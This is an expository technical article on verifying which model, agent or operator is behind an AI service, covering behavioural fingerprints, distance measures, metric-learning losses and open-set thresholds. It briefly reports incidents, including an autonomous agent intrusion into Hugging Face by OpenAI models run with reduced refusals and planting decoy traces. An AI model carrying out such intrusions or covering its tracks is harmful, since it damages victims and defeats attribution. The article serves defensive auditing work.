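# Authenticating AI agents, model weights and operators from noisy behavioural and telemetry signals

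## What has to be authenticated, and what evidence is available

Authenticating an AI system means testing a claim about what software is acting, where it came from or who runs it. The verifier, who tests the claim, may be a customer, an auditor, a website, the owner of a model or somebody defending a network. Cryptography sometimes settles the question. When it doesn't, the verifier has to reason from the system's behaviour and from telemetry (records of its activity, such as requests, timings and commands), both of which vary from one occasion to the next.

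A customer who buys answers from a large language model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, sends text to an endpoint and gets text back. The endpoint is a web address that the provider has labelled with the model's name. The name is only a string, as Bruckner points out in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), and nothing in the exchange proves which model wrote the answer. The provider could keep the money saved by running a smaller model, an older version or a quantised copy, which holds the model's numbers at lower precision to save computation. It could also do this for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing such services, calls this partial substitution, and no single response can expose it.

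### Weights, endpoints, agents and operators

The customer is asking about an endpoint. People also ask about weights, agents and operators, and it is easy to confuse these questions.

Weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. They stay the same until somebody retrains or edits them, but they do not identify a single running system. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity even if they behave differently. Weights can also be derived from another model's, since developers routinely fine-tune (train a little further) somebody else's model. A company can then present the result as its own work. The model card, a document in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, is not much help here because it has no cryptographic tie to the file.

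An endpoint is one place where somebody runs a set of weights for others. Bruckner separates it from the checkpoint (the exact saved version of the weights that the endpoint claims to run) and from the family (all the checkpoints with a common ancestry). A test can place an endpoint in the Llama family without identifying its checkpoint. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where the answers come from. They found the services' addresses in the code or text of 187 research papers. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. A paper that used such a service to test GPT-5 may have tested a different model.

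An agent is a model together with its instructions and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, returns their results and decides when to stop. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at the agent level, because an attacker can insert new instructions into the prompt, steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a useful identity record for an agent would contain: the agent instance, the operator, the human or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and evidence for reconstructing its actions later. The list does not include the underlying model as a separate item, so a record could meet this standard without answering the customer's question.

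The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent or account and is responsible for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the goal as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. This is hard even when firms are honest, because an account record may not identify a single agent if several share an API key. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys.

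| Object | A typical claim | Who wants it checked | Who might lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | "We trained this model from scratch" | The owner of an earlier model, or a buyer | A developer who fine-tuned and renamed another's model |
| Endpoint | "This address serves model X, version Y" | Customers, researchers, the developer of X | The provider, a reseller, or an intruder who controls the routing |
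| Agent | "This coding assistant runs model X in harness H" | The developer who uses it, or a site it visits | The remote service, or a program posing as the agent |
| Operator | "Company Z runs this agent" | Websites, victims, investigators | Anyone using a borrowed or stolen account |

Authenticating one of these objects doesn't authenticate the others. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to its model Claude Mythos to about 40 companies because of what it could do in cyberattacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group got in on the day of the announcement and kept using the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the access credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. If those accounts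 are right, the model would have passed a fingerprint test and the credentials would have passed a check, even though the people using them were unauthorized. Conversely, a well-known company can remain an agent's operator but change the underlying model overnight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore asks developers to signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, so that others know to check again.

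A cryptographic key proves that the responder holds it, but the holder can use it with any model. An agent's identity token may well include fields for model, provider and version, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) expects, but the issuer asserts their values, and checking the key does not verify them.

### What the verifier can see

The best position is to hold the weights, which is called white-box access. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives limited internal information, and black-box access, which allows only queries. A model owner who has downloaded a suspect model has white-box access and can compare its weights directly with their own.

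The next kind of evidence is token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return part of that list, which is very useful to a verifier because it shows which other tokens were likely, in addition to the one that appears in the output.

Most customers see only the text a model returns, but they choose the questions and can repeat each one as often as they are willing to pay for.

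Actions (tool calls, file edits, commands and page requests) rank below text as evidence about the model, because a harness shapes both what goes into the model and what happens to its output. The ranking is only rough, since a verifier that records actions may also see text. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the verifier runs a coding agent's harness on its own machine and records a trajectory, the ordered record of one task with the model's messages, the tool results and the changes to the code. A website that an agent visits has only the requests it receives.

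The defender with the least evidence has only the traces left on an attacked machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion by an autonomous agent system into the company, which hosts models and datasets. The company's staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and guess that the harness was for security research. They could not name the model, but thought it might be a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Neither guess quite fitted what OpenAI (2026) announced five days after the disclosure, which was that a combination of its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and all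 ran with reduced refusals.

OpenAI had noticed the activity independently, and combining the two investigations gave the answer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as typical. The victim of an agent sees actions, source accounts and network traffic. The vendor that hosts the model sees each call and the account that pays for it, but not what the agent then does in the world. Neither can on its own connect the agent to an account. If an operator runs open weights on its own hardware, there is no vendor to hold these records.

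### Why everything except the weights is noisy

A file of weights is the only item on the list that reads the same every time. If two copies are identical, their hashes (short numbers computed from each file's contents) will match. If someone has fine-tuned one of them, the hashes will differ, but a numerical comparison of the two files will still give the same result on every run.

The most obvious source of noise is random sampling, which is deliberate. The service normally picks each token at random in proportion to the probabilities the model computes, and a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more or less likely to be picked. Bruckner asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, thirty times each. GPT-4o gave varied answers, including 42, 37 and 57, whereas Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. A single "42" is therefore weak evidence for either model, but thirty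 answers are quite informative.

A verifier who controls the temperature can set it to zero, so that the service always takes the most likely token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but some randomness remains because computers round the results of arithmetic. Rounding means that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors add up long sums in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batch size as the most common cause. In its tests on OpenAI's API, over thousands of completions with fixed random seeds, divergences were sparse and fell at a small number of token positions.

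Even sparse differences can matter, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of a long answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports earlier experiments with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, all without random sampling. Accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Models trained to reason at length diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Other models are more stable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one reasoning model with 8 billion parameters had a standard deviation in accuracy of 5 to 7% on those problems in a common number format, while an ordinary chat model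 of the same size showed no variation. A verifier therefore probably can't use one tolerance in every case.

A verifier that sees the token probabilities still faces this problem, because rounding affects the probabilities before it affects any text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies this variation in the probabilities. The verifier can avoid the problem by rerunning the request and checking for an exact match, but only if the model, software and device are all fixed and the software adds numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. *DiFR* (2025) describes this case and explains that it is rare because real providers mix processor types and write their own code. It predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary.

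Honest providers also deliberately wrap the customer's text in different templates and quantise to different degrees. In Bruckner's data, with temperature at zero, 90.4% of question-language combinations produced the same answer every time within a single provider, but only 84.5% did when he pooled each model's providers. *API-TAIL* concludes that a verifier has to accept all of a model's many legitimate deployments and still catch a substitute.

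The same agent leaves quite different records when it books flights and when it repairs code. The same model also takes different routes through the same task in different harnesses, so Wang and colleagues build separate references for each harness. Traces on an attacked machine are even less reliable, because the intruder may have planted some of them. Hugging Face, for example, had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

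### The parts of an identity test

Because the signals are noisy, a verifier compares samples rather than single observations. In the first step, enrolment, the verifier collects samples from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API, and reduces them to a fingerprint, which is a measured summary of behaviour. That behaviour may arise on its own or be planted deliberately (Liu and colleagues call the planted kind a watermark). Later, the verifier takes fresh samples from the system in question and measures how far they are from this reference fingerprint. If the trusted source was misidentified, every later comparison uses the wrong reference.

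The verifier can get useful samples by waiting for ordinary traffic or by sending a probe, which is an input or situation that draws out distinguishing behaviour. Bruckner's request for a random number is a probe. Wang and colleagues use small programming jobs. In one, they make the first test run fail with a temporary error, then record whether the agent tries again or looks for the cause.

The comparison can be used for verification or identification. Verification is one-to-one and tests whether an endpoint matches model X, as the provider claims. Identification is a one-to-many search for the matching model. Hugging Face faced this problem in July, when there was no claim to test and any model might have been responsible. Identification is harder, if only because every extra candidate adds another chance of an accidental match.

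Identification is harder still in what specialists call an open-set setting, where the sample may come from something that nobody enrolled. The July intrusion was an extreme case because one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and no outside verifier could have held a reference for it. A method that always returns the nearest match would have named some other model, perhaps with high confidence. Wang and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a claim: supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or "unknown" if the evidence matches no enrolled model well enough.

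Any such test can accept a false claim (a false accept) or reject a true one (a false reject), and making it stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Researchers measure how often each error happens by running trials where they know the truth. Bruckner's genuine trials compare two halves of one model's answers, and his impostor trials compare half of one model's answers with half of another's. The consequences of each error depend on who is using the test. For a customer, a false accept means paying for a model that did not produce the answers. A false reject can amount to accusing an honest reseller of fraud. Bruckner therefore reports his anomalies as statistical deviations, because updated weights or an openly permitted quantisation could produce the same result. Similarly, when a fingerprint matches a particular substitute, Zhang and colleagues treat the match as support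 for that identity and not as proof.

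## Turning noisy behaviour into a fingerprint that can be compared

To measure how far a fresh sample is from a reference, a verifier has to convert both to the same numerical form. It cleans each raw record, measures features such as word frequencies or how often an agent retries a failed command, and combines them into a vector (a list of numbers) or a probability distribution.

Even simple probes need their answers cleaned. When Bruckner asks for random numbers in four languages, "42", "42." and the same number in Arabic digits should count as one answer, because a verifier that counted them separately would partly be measuring formatting. His program strips punctuation, ignores capitals, converts other numerals to Latin digits and keeps the first word. It also sorts replies into valid, invalid, refused and empty, and 97.6% were valid. Refusals carry a little information about identity,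 but Bruckner leaves them out of the fingerprint because a change in a service's safety layer could alter them. The valid answers form forty distributions for each model, one for each combination of ten tasks and four languages.

### What to discard

Cleaning should also remove anything that predicts identity only because of how the samples were collected. Suppose a verifier collects all its samples of model A from agents that book flights and all those of model B from agents that repair code. Almost any classifier will separate the two by airport codes, and it will fail the first time model A repairs code. Credentials, hostnames and file paths cause the same problem.

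Research on synthetic speech provides a measured example. It tries to trace a fake recording to the program that generated it, so the identities are software, as they are for language models. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Stan and colleagues in which the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 once the speaker's voice was held constant. Much of the higher score presumably came from recognising voices rather than generators.

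Firc and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers to separate single pairs of generators. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. Random guessing would give 50%. The EER was 39% for a speech generator called Bark and its smaller version, which share their training data, but 2% for the smaller version and a variant of Bark with different training data. The classifiers seem to have relied mainly on traces of the training data.

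A verifier should not treat the name a model gives as proof of its identity. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that only a few models could correctly name even their own family. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and openchat_3.5 as ChatGPT, usually a sign that developers had trained the model on another model's output. A provider can also put any name it likes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the customer's text. The wrong answers do differ from model to model, though, and Pasquini and colleagues got useful evidence from the question "Who created you?" That evidence is less useful against a reseller who has written an answer in advance.

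The easiest way to remove the effect of task content is to give every system the same task. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 models on the same 10,000 prompts, always pairing answers to the same prompt, so differences in topic cannot separate the models. A defender who has only logs can't choose the tasks, so the next best option is to strip out the content and collect every candidate's reference samples from a wide range of tasks.

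To check that this has worked, the verifier tests on conditions that were not used in training. Pasquini and colleagues tested only with system prompts that had not appeared in training. Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025) used different speakers for training, enrolment and testing in *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*. They also built some fingerprints from recordings of identical sentences and others from recordings of different sentences. This made no notable difference, which suggests that their system was not relying on the words.

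A fingerprint should differ a lot between models and very little within one. Pasquini and colleagues used these two conditions to choose probes, with a simple search that reduced about 50 candidate questions to eight. They found that questions that distinguish models poorly on their own could still improve the set, because some separate only certain models or work only in certain setups.

### Fixed distances

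Bruckner compares distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the reference gives answer *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the endpoint gives it with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

The divergence is measured in bits and lies between 0 and 1. If one of the two models is chosen by a fair coin toss and the verifier sees a single answer from it, the divergence is the average amount of information that the answer gives about which model produced it.

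Suppose the reference model returns 42, 37 and 57 with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the endpoint returns them with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The midpoints are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The sum for the reference model is 0.0760 − 0.0667 + 0, or about 0.0093, and the sum for the endpoint is −0.0680 + 0.0771 + 0, or about 0.0091. The divergence is their average, about 0.009 bits. If the endpoint always returns 47 instead, the two models have no answers in common and the divergence is 1 bit, so one answer is enough to tell them apart.

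Whether 0.009 bits is a real difference depends on the number of answers. Two samples of thirty answers each from this example's reference model would differ by about 0.024 bits on average by chance alone, so a measured 0.009 would be no reason for suspicion. With 3,000 answers in each sample, the average chance difference would be only about 0.0002 bits, and 0.009 would be a clear difference, though perhaps not an important one. Bruckner makes better use of small samples by averaging the divergence over every combination of task and language where both models have at least ten valid answers.

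This only works if answers repeat. When an endpoint writes whole paragraphs, hardly any two are identical, and the formula gives something close to 1 bit even for two samples from the same model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the problem by using a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that is large when two answers are similar. With *x* and *x′* drawn from one source and *y* and *y′* from the other,

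$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The formula compares the average similarity within each source to the average similarity between them. The crudest kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. With that kernel, the squared MMD in the number example is 0.38 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.02, and against the model that always outputs 47 it is 1.38. A kernel that counts shared phrases would measure partial similarity between paragraphs. The choice of kernel matters because a test based on shared phrases could easily miss a model that differs only in its arithmetic.

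When each sample is a vector, the verifier can average the vectors from enrolment into a template and compute the cosine of the angle between a fresh vector **x** and the template **t**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{t})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of **x** and **t** is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging several samples into a template reduces the effect of quirks in any one sample, and Chhibber and colleagues found that their results improved consistently as they put more recordings into each template. Word-frequency vectors from ordinary English all have high cosine similarity, because everybody uses "the" often. To correct for this, the verifier can first subtract the average of all the enrolled vectors from both **x** and **t**, so that only differences from the average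 count.

Cosine similarity ignores how much each feature normally varies. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$d_M(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

Here **μ** is the reference mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 40 between samples, and 30% of them contain a bulleted list, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An endpoint that averages 240 words and 40% is one standard deviation above the mean on length and five above it on lists. If the two features vary independently, its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1, nearly all of it due to the lists. For vectors of 384 numbers, Σ has 73,920 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen enrolment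 samples, so a verifier has to simplify it, for example by ignoring the correlations.

The vectors may be simple counts or embeddings, which a neural network computes so that similar samples get nearby vectors. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* uses a ready-made text-embedding model to turn each answer into 4,096 numbers. It then measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the vectors for two models' answers to the same prompt, and averages this distance over all the prompts. Nobody trained the embedding model to recognise language models, so the distance is still fixed.

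### Learned distances

A new system prompt may well change a model's answers more than a new model would, and a general-purpose distance cannot separate the two changes. Metric learning is meant to solve this by training the embedding on labelled samples, so that those from the same identity end up close together whatever the circumstances and those from different identities end up far apart. The loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, defines what counts as close and far.

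Contrastive loss pulls two samples of the same identity together and pushes two samples of different identities apart until a given margin separates them, as *Metric Learning for Session-based Recommendations* (2021) describes. In a common form, a pair from the same identity at distance *d* has a loss of *d*², and a pair from different identities has a loss of max(0, *m* − *d*)², where *m* is the margin. With a margin of 1, two samples of the same model at distance 0.3 add 0.09 to the loss. Two samples of different models add 0.36 at distance 0.4 and nothing at any distance above 1.

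Triplet loss compares distances instead of setting a target for each. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, take a photograph of a face (the anchor *a*), another photograph of the same person (the positive *p*) and one of somebody else (the negative *n*). With *f* as the embedding, the loss is

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+\alpha\right).$$

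Schroff and colleagues set the margin α to 0.2. If the squared distance is 0.3 to the same identity and 0.4 to the other, the loss is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.1. The order is already right, but the gap is too small, so training continues to widen it. If the second squared distance were 0.6, the loss would be zero and the network would learn nothing from that triplet. Most triplets in a large collection are this easy, so they look for harder ones. They prefer negatives that are further away than the positive but still inside the margin, like the one at 0.4, because the very hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same vector.

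Schroff and colleagues also argue that contrastive loss pushes all the images of a person towards a single point, while triplet loss allows them to spread out. They did not test this, but *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) later found that triplet loss preserved more variation within and between classes and gave better results on four image datasets. This might be an advantage for language models, whose behaviour legitimately varies with the setup, but results on small pictures of digits, birds and cars are weak evidence. The choice of loss may also matter less than the literature suggests. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) compared published methods with these two old losses and found that papers had "drastically overstated" their improvements.

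Margin-softmax losses begin with an ordinary classifier. The network has one output for each training identity, and a function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, represent each identity by a direction in space and score a sample by the cosine of its angle θ to each direction. During training they add a margin *m* to the angle for the correct identity *y*, which makes the task artificially harder:

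$$L=\ln\left(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\left[s\cos\theta_j-s\cos(\theta_y+m)\right]\right).$$

The paper uses a scale *s* of 64 and a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Suppose a sample lies 60 degrees from the correct identity's direction and 80 degrees from its nearest rival's. Without the margin, the correct identity scores 32 and the rival about 11. With the margin, the correct identity's score drops to about 1.5, below the rival's, so the network has to move the sample much closer to the correct direction.

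A plain classifier has a fixed list of identities and needs further training to add one. All three losses avoid this because they train an embedding network that can be used without the list. Contrastive and triplet losses train the network only on whether samples match, so it has no outputs for particular identities. ArcFace needs the list during training, but Deng and colleagues discard the classification layer afterwards and test the remaining network on people who were not in the training data. To enrol somebody new, the verifier runs a few samples through the network and stores the resulting vectors.

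The system usually stores the average of an identity's embedded examples, called a prototype. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) includes this step in training. Each round picks some classes at random, averages a few embedded examples of each, and classifies further examples by their distances to these averages. The network is therefore trained on the same operation it will perform when a new identity arrives.

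*Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (Pilarek, Musialek and Górska, 2026) combines several of these parts in a biometric system. The system uses an embedding trained with triplet loss and enrols each finger as the average of seven images. The paper reports an equal error rate of 1.57% on its largest dataset, though performance was sensitive to changes of equipment when data was scarce.

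### LLMmap as a worked case

Pasquini and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. The 42 models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, but the method is a good example of what a learned distance can do.

LLMmap sends eight questions to an application. A ready-made embedding model turns each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers, and a trainable layer compresses each question-answer pair to 384. A small transformer, the kind of network language models use, then combines the eight pairs into a single vector of 384 numbers. The trainable part has only about 8 million parameters.

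To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each model. These varied the temperature and the system prompt, and some added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. Training used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of one model in different applications and pushes apart those of different models. Unlike a fixed distance, the network is therefore trained directly to ignore the setup. To identify a model, the system finds the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.

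A conventional classifier trained on the same data, with one output per model, was right 95.3% of the time. Nearest-vector matching was right 91% of the time for models that the encoder had seen in training. Pasquini and colleagues then removed one model, trained the encoder on the other 41, added the missing model's vector to the database and tested whether the system could recognise it. Repeating this for each of the 42 models gave an average accuracy of 81.2%. Guessing would have scored about 2%, so the encoder had learned something general about language models. But enrolling a model without retraining the encoder lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and a verifier will have to enrol models this way whenever new ones come out.

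### When learning helps

Firc and colleagues tested whether training on pairs, which works well for recognising faces and voices, is the best way to recognise speech generators. All the systems used the same underlying speech network, the same data and the same number of passes through the data. One learned to classify recordings from 24 generators by their source, and then compared recordings by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The others learned to judge whether the same generator had produced two recordings, and differed mainly in how they selected the pairs.

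On new recordings from the dataset used for development, the system trained by classification had an EER of 8.61%, while the pairwise systems had 12 to 15%. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that limited false accepts to 0.1%, where the classification system accepted about 19% of genuine matches and the pairwise systems 9 to 11%. Nearly all the variation in the pairwise embeddings was in about 13 directions, compared with about 121 for classification. This can't fully explain the difference, because the classification system did at least as well when Firc and colleagues restricted it to ten dimensions. The pairwise systems confused some closely related generators much more often than the classification system did, but others much less often.

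All the systems had high equal error rates, about 28 to 32%, on a second dataset, STOPA, whose recordings were unlike the training data. Firc and colleagues consider the systems' ranking on STOPA only indicative. They also caution that other metric-learning losses might do better.

Chhibber and colleagues tested different ways of comparing vectors from the same embedding. They trained the embedding on nine generators with an ArcFace-style loss, then enrolled five other generators from STOPA by averaging their embeddings. They trained some comparison methods on the enrolled generators ("few-shot") but not others ("zero-shot"). One method was a Siamese network, which passes both vectors through the same layers before comparing them. The impostor recordings came either from the other enrolled generators or from five unenrolled ones.

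| Comparison method | Trained on the enrolled generators? | EER, familiar impostors | EER, unfamiliar impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | 29.91% | 16.43% |
| Siamese network | No | 42.21% | 42.74% |
| Siamese network | Yes | 17.72% | 23.47% |
| Small classifier | Yes | 13.11% | 21.57% |

The few-shot Siamese network and the small classifier both beat cosine similarity on familiar impostors but lost to it on unfamiliar ones. The classifier did better than the Siamese network in both cases. Probably the trained methods had learned what separated those five generators, and the unfamiliar ones differed in other ways. The trained methods also make enrolment harder, because adding a generator means retraining the comparison. Without training on the enrolled generators, the Siamese network did little better than chance.

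The cosine method also used a learned embedding, so this result doesn't count against learning in general. The number of identities in training may matter more. Schroff and colleagues trained on about 8 million people, and Deng and colleagues on 85,000 in one of their main training sets. Pasquini and colleagues had 42 language models, and the speech studies had 24 and nine generators. A network probably has to learn how faces differ in general to tell 85,000 people apart, but it may learn little about generators beyond the nine it was trained on.

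Learning therefore looks most useful when the verifier can train on many identities, or can simulate the variation the embedding should ignore, as LLMmap does with system prompts. It also helps when the candidates are known in advance and rarely change. Verifiers of AI systems seldom have such a stable set of candidates, and a simple method can be the better choice when new models keep appearing. In *Say Shibboleth*, a study of cyberattacks by AI agents, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found that counts of short character sequences generalised better to new models than the learned comparisons they tried, even though two of the researchers had helped build LLMmap.

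## Deciding when to accept, reject or answer "unknown"

A verifier needs a threshold to turn a measured distance into a decision. Under Bruckner's rule, the verifier accepts the claim that an endpoint serves model X if the endpoint's distance from X's reference is at most τ, and rejects it otherwise.

### Two errors and one threshold

With *d* as the distance measured in a trial, the two error rates are

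$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{impostor trials with } d\le\tau}{\text{all impostor trials}},\qquad \mathrm{FRR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine trials with } d>\tau}{\text{all genuine trials}}.$$

Suppose a verifier checks 100 impostor claims and 100 genuine ones. At a threshold of 0.20, it accepts 3 impostors and rejects 12 genuine claims, so the false accept rate (FAR) is 3% and the false reject rate (FRR) is 12%. At 0.25, both rates are 6%, which is the equal error rate. At 0.30, the FAR is 15% and the FRR is 2%.

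A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine claims accepted against the false accept rate at every threshold. A detection error tradeoff (DET) curve plots the false reject rate against the false accept rate, usually on stretched axes that make small rates readable. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random genuine trial has a smaller distance than a random impostor trial. Guessing gives 0.5, and Bruckner got 0.971 with his full set of probes.

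The equal error rate is useful for comparing methods, but few verifiers would choose to operate there. Scagnetto (2026), in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, trained a network to recognise people from heartbeat recordings and got an equal error rate of 2.53%. At a threshold that accepted only 0.1% of impostors, the network rejected 9.2% of genuine claims, and at 0.01% it rejected 18%. An auditor who publishes accusations would instead want to reject very few honest endpoints, and would have to miss more substitutes as a result.

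### Why closed-set accuracy says nothing about strangers

A one-to-many search can also accept a sample but assign it to the wrong identity. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, therefore count three errors: accepting an unenrolled identity, rejecting an enrolled one, and confusing one enrolled identity with another.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, measure these errors with two rates. The system accepts a match when its score is at least θ. The correct classification rate is the share of samples from enrolled identities where the right identity scores highest and reaches θ. The false positive rate is the share of samples from strangers where any enrolled identity reaches θ. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the first rate against the second as θ changes.

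When θ is at its lowest, the system accepts everything, so the correct classification rate equals closed-set accuracy and the false positive rate is 100%. A closed-set accuracy of 98% therefore describes a system that matches every unknown source to a known one, and it doesn't show how many correct matches the system would lose at a higher θ.

A threshold strict enough to reject nearly all unknown inputs can also reject most known ones. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. When the threshold let 10% of the Devanagari characters pass as digits, the network still recognised 90% of the real digits. When it let only 1% pass, the network recognised 8% of the real digits, and at 0.1% it recognised none.

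Softmax is part of the cause. It divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, using only the differences between their raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 6 and 5 give the first class a probability of 97.6%, and so do scores of 2, −2 and −3. An input unlike anything in the training data can therefore be classified as confidently as a typical member of a class.

Some popular summary figures leave out information needed to judge these decisions. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that the area under an ROC curve for known against unknown samples doesn't measure whether the known ones got the right name. Averaging the rates of correct acceptance for known models and correct rejection for unknown ones hides the effect of the threshold. In the coding-agent tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, one change of calibration cut false acceptance of unknown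 models to 2.5% and correct acceptance of known ones to 58.75%, but barely changed the average.

### Rules for answering "unknown"

The simplest rule is to set a threshold for the best match. Pilarek and colleagues compare a vein image with every enrolled prototype and accept the most similar one only if its cosine similarity is high enough. They set the threshold using "pseudo-unknowns", people whose images they hold but do not enrol. For example, they can choose a threshold that keeps false accepts of these people below a fixed limit.

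A single cut-off suits some identities better than others. When asked for a random number, GPT-4o gave varied answers while Qwen3-Max always answered 42, so a cut-off loose enough for GPT-4o would probably be too loose for Qwen3-Max. The verifier can set a separate cut-off for each model if it has enough enrolment samples.

Another rule uses the margin between the claimed model's score and the best score of any other model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". It scores each of 94 enrolled models by the log probability that the model would give the endpoint's answers. In an audit of 96 endpoints, the 92 that matched their claims had a median margin of +1.6 per question, and the lowest was +0.12. The four mismatches had margins of −7.0, −2.4, −0.9 and −0.25. Parikh calls the last a near miss because it is about as far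 below zero as the weakest matches are above it.

A verifier can require both a close match and a clear margin over the next-closest model, because either test alone can lead it to accept the wrong model. If a sample is at distance 0.10 from model A and 0.11 from its sibling B, a verifier using only a cut-off of 0.2 would accept A, although B is almost as likely. If the distances are 0.60 and 0.90, the margin is wide enough that a verifier using only the margin could accept A, but the sample is far from both models and probably comes from neither.

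A separate detector can learn how to combine match scores and distances. Wang, Xie and colleagues feed summaries of both into a logistic regression, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. They train it on samples from enrolled models and from four models they left out of the reference library. The detector decides only whether to accept the leading candidate.

The choice of left-out examples matters a lot. Dhamija and colleagues call them "known unknowns", as opposed to "unknown unknowns", which appear only in use. When they trained the digit network with handwritten letters as the known unknowns, it also learned to reject photographs, but training with photographs did not teach it to reject letters, which look much more like digits. By analogy, a verifier of language models should use close relatives of the enrolled models as known unknowns, since a detector trained only on very different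 models may accept a close relative.

Dhamija and colleagues also trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when given a known unknown. When 1% of Devanagari characters were wrongly accepted, this training raised the share of digits recognised from 8% to 96%. In a harder test, with colour photographs as the known classes and house numbers as the unknowns, it reduced the share of photographs recognised from 46% to 43%.

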